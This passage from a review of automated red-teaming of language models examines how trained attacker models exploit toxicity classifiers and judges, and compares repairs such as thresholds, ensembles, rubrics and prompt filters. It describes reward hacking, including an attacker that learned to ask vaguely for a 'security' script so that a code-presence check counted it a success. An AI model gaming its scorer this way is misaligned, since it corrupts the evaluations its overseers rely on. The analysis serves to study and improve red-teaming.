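The comparison also doesn't isolate the threshold, because DiveR-CT changes the novelty bonus too. The curiosity-driven search compares each new prompt's meaning with the average of all earlier prompts. After 10,000 prompts, an exact repeat changes that average by at most about 0.0002, so an attacker can keep repeating an unusual question while its bonus barely falls. DiveR-CT compares the prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours, which are all copies after 16 repeats. When Zhao and colleagues gave the curiosity-driven search this new bonus, its prompts became more varied, but still less varied than DiveR-CT's. The threshold therefore seems to increase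 variety, but they did not use the second classifier in that comparison.

A threshold does least to prevent exploitation of the classifier when the target is safe. If replies about neighbours average only 0.1, the attacker has to ask about kettles six times in seven to bring the average up to 0.7. Training keeps raising λ until the average reaches that level, so in practice the search maximises the score again. Against two safety-trained chatbots, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the curiosity-driven search's hit rate fell sharply with its weight fixed, while DiveR-CT's hit rate stayed at the chosen level. Zhao and colleagues count this control as a strength. But DiveR-CT may have made up the shortfall with false positives, and the main paper reports no rescoring for those targets.

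### Combining several classifiers

If classifiers make different mistakes, a text that fools one of them should score lower on the others. How much this helps depends on how far their errors agree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If *J* scorers have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between them, the error of their average score has variance

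σ² · (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent scorers that would do equally well.

| Scorers in the ensemble | Worth, if ρ = 0 | Worth, if ρ = 0.5 | Worth, if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

If classifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of classifiers reduces error no more than averaging two with independent errors. In the earlier bell-curve example with a safe target, harm made up 20% of a reply's score on average. Averaging five classifiers would raise that share to 56% if their errors were independent, but only to 29% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

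Afrin and Shihab also bound how far a search can be misled when it picks the best of *K* candidates. The bound grows with √(*v* log *K*), where *v* limits the spread of the averaged error. If *v* shrinks in line with the variance, an ensemble of five classifiers with a correlation of 0.5 allows a search over 100,000 candidates with the same bound that one classifier reaches at 1,000.

The bound applies to an adaptive search only if, given everything observed so far, the errors still average zero and vary no more than before. An attacker trained on the scores is likely to violate that condition because it learns which prompts the classifiers score too highly.

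Researchers also cannot detect an error shared by all the classifiers by looking for disagreement among them. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any amount to a reply's true quality and subtracting it from every scorer's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If ten classifiers all give 0.9 to a refusal, researchers cannot tell from the scores alone whether the reply is harmful or all ten made the same mistake. They need outside evidence, such as human labels, or further assumptions.

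Most experiments on ensembles concern the reward models used to train chatbots. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all members shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when each member had its own pretraining run than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. Ensembles of toxicity classifiers may also have shared errors, since several popular classifiers are fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, and Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw published.

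*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied ways of combining scores that are more cautious than averaging. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) summarises them as using the lowest score in the ensemble, or giving less weight to a reward when the members' scores disagree. Using the lowest score would have helped with the refusals that the hate-speech classifier wrongly flagged, because Llama Guard scored them close to zero. But the classifiers detect different things, so a search that requires both to flag a reply will miss rude replies that Llama Guard scores as safe, and politely worded dangerous advice.

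Red-teaming research offers little direct evidence on whether combining classifiers makes them harder to exploit. Casper and colleagues used ensembles of five classifiers, and their attackers still exploited the ensembles trained on CREAK and on ChatGPT's labels. The five classifiers in each ensemble learned from the same labels, so they probably shared many errors. A useful experiment would run the same search with one toxicity classifier and with several unrelated ones, and have people label the hits from both.

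### Scoring the prompt and the reply together

A classifier that reads only the reply can mistake an objection for an insult, as the ToxiGen classifier seems to have done with the remark about a Chinese cook. *Active Attacks* instead scores each prompt together with its reply, using Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model. One of its printed prompts asks whether it is wrong to dislike someone of a different race. Answering "no" would be hateful and answering "yes" would be harmless, so the scorer needs the question to distinguish them. However, the mention of race in the question could also affect the score. Llama Guard 2 labeled this prompt as hate, but the paper's table lists prompts and categories without the replies, so readers can't check whether the label came from the reply or from the mention of race.

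At regular intervals during the search, the researchers also fine-tune the target model to refuse the successful prompts found so far, then restart the attacker from its original weights. Prompts that used to work no longer earn a reward, so the restarted attacker has to find different ones. After five rounds, the variety of the prompts had levelled off.

Fine-tuning the target to refuse the prompts that the search finds should remove some false positives, but only by making the target less useful. If the classifier wrongly flags the target's answer to a question about cats, the researchers will train the target to refuse questions about cats. If the classifier flags refusals, fine-tuning can't help, because the target will refuse more often. Each round also makes real harm rarer, which tends to raise the share of hits that are errors.

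After the full procedure, Llama Guard 2 rated more than 99% of the replies from each of four fine-tuned targets as safe, across prompts from several attack methods. If most of those replies were refusals, as the training intended, Llama Guard 2 rarely misclassifies refusals as harmful. Other kinds of harmless answers could still have earned rewards during the search.

The researchers repeated the search on one target with HarmAug-Guard, another guard model, as the scorer.

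| Search | Hit rate by HarmAug-Guard | Variety of prompts (cosine distance) |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet alone | 82.0% ± 5.3 | 0.47 |
| GFlowNet with a changing target | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 0.53 |

They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of classifier. The swap suggests that the training procedure can reach a high hit rate with more than one classifier. It doesn't show that the hits are harmful, because HarmAug-Guard determined both the attacker's reward and its hit rate, as Llama Guard 2 had in the main experiment. An attacker that exploited each classifier in turn could produce the same results. Scoring each search's hits with the other search's classifier would have been a better test, though not an independent one. HarmAug is a distillation method that trains a small guard model to imitate a larger one, so the two classifiers may share errors.

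The paper reports 87.35 ± 0.15 both for this experiment and for the same attacker in a separate table that compares attackers. Two different classifiers are unlikely to produce the same mean and spread, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

Zhao and colleagues made a similar swap in the other direction, replacing their usual classifier with Llama Guard 2. DiveR-CT again produced more varied prompts than its rivals, and it also found attacks related to cybersecurity, which it had not found before. Changing the classifier changed what counted as a success, so a search's results with two different classifiers don't measure the same thing.

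### Rubrics

A toxicity classifier applies the same standard of harm to every text, whereas a rubric defines success for a particular goal, and a language model judges the reply against it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to write the rubrics. For each goal, such as getting the target to produce insults or threats, the model wrote five yes-or-no questions, phrased so that "yes" meant the target had done it. A rubric for insults might ask whether the reply demeans a person, and a reply that insults a kettle would fail that test.

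The attacker earned a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and, in the best-performing version, −0.2 for output from which no attack could be extracted. Every success earned the same reward, so the attacker gained nothing by making a successful reply more extreme. This threshold is stricter than DiveR-CT's because it applies to each reply separately.

Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant examples of reward hacking. They had seen more reward hacking in earlier experiments, where the reward came from garak, an open-source tool that checks replies with simple programs. The program for malware only tested whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, and the target's reply counted as a success whether or not the code was dangerous.

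The rubrics may explain some of the improvement, but the later experiments also trained on many goals at once. Padmakumar and colleagues credit both the attacker's detailed instructions and the varied rewards, although the instructions they print from the earlier experiments are about as detailed. They based this judgement on reading examples and did no human evaluation of success rates.

Their success rates can't settle the question either. On the goals used in training, such as insults, profanity and identity attacks, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, against 34% for the same model before training. A larger judge measured success with the same generated rubrics, so a flaw in a rubric could have raised both the reward and the final result. On new goals, where garak's programs judged success, the same attacker improved from 21% to 29%. But those goals concerned malware, faulty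 code and similar problems, so the toxicity goals had no independent check.

Padmakumar and colleagues also compared two choices of judge during training: Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and the target itself. Attackers generally succeeded more often when trained with the target as judge. But one of the three targets was Qwen3-8B, for which the two choices are identical, and the other two were larger models, so size could explain the result. A target that judges itself may also fail to recognise the kinds of harm that it has not learned to avoid.

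### Filtering the attacks

OpenAI's red-teaming model, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), combines a rubric with filters on the prompts. For attacks that try to get a model to break its content rules, the reward uses the rubric to rate how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer for the rule in question. The attacker is trained to raise this rating, and the defending model is trained at the same time to lower it.

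This definition should deal with refusals, because a refusal is far from a maximally harmful answer even if it repeats many of the request's words. Unlike a threshold, however, it keeps increasing the attacker's reward as the reply approaches the top of the scale. This encourages the attacker to find replies that the judge overrates, such as confident instructions that would not work.

One filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Wallace and colleagues explain that the reply gives the user nothing materially new. In a toxicity search, the same rule would remove hits in which the attacker writes an insult and the target repeats it. It would also block many of the offensive prompts from the gradient search that caused the classifier to call a harmless answer unsafe.

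The other filter rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user. Like a fluency term, it discourages implausible prompts, but it is a pass-or-fail test, so a higher score can't make up for implausibility. Harmless replies to plausible questions pass both filters. The description of the reward doesn't include results with and without the rubric or the filters, so their separate effects are unknown.

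### The errors each repair removes

No single fix addresses every kind of false positive, and several fixes address the same kind. A researcher can read a sample of the hits and choose a fix that suits the errors in the sample.

| Repair | False positives it can remove | False positives that remain | Evidence that it reduces exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency term | High scores drawn by gibberish | Harmless replies to ordinary questions, including refusals | One gradient-search comparison, judged by classifiers |
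| Threshold on the average score | Those the search finds only by pushing the score higher than necessary | Harmless replies that help to meet the threshold, especially with a safe target | One check with a second classifier; the novelty bonus changed too |
| Ensemble | Errors that only some of the classifiers make | Errors that all of them make | Experiments on chatbot reward models, not toxicity classifiers |
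| Scoring prompt and reply together | Replies that look offensive only out of context | Harmless replies flagged because of the prompt | No experiment isolates it |
| Safety training during the search | Flagged answers that the target learns to replace with refusals | Flagged refusals | No experiment isolates it |
| Rubric for a specific goal | Text with the right surface features but not the harm in question | Replies that the judge or the rubric gets wrong | The researchers' reading of examples; the number of goals changed too |
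| Filter on attacks that contain the harm | Replies that only repeat or translate the attacker's words | Harmless replies to inoffensive prompts | No experiment isolates it |
| Filter on implausible conversations | High scores drawn by unnatural prompts | Harmless replies in plausible conversations | No experiment isolates it |
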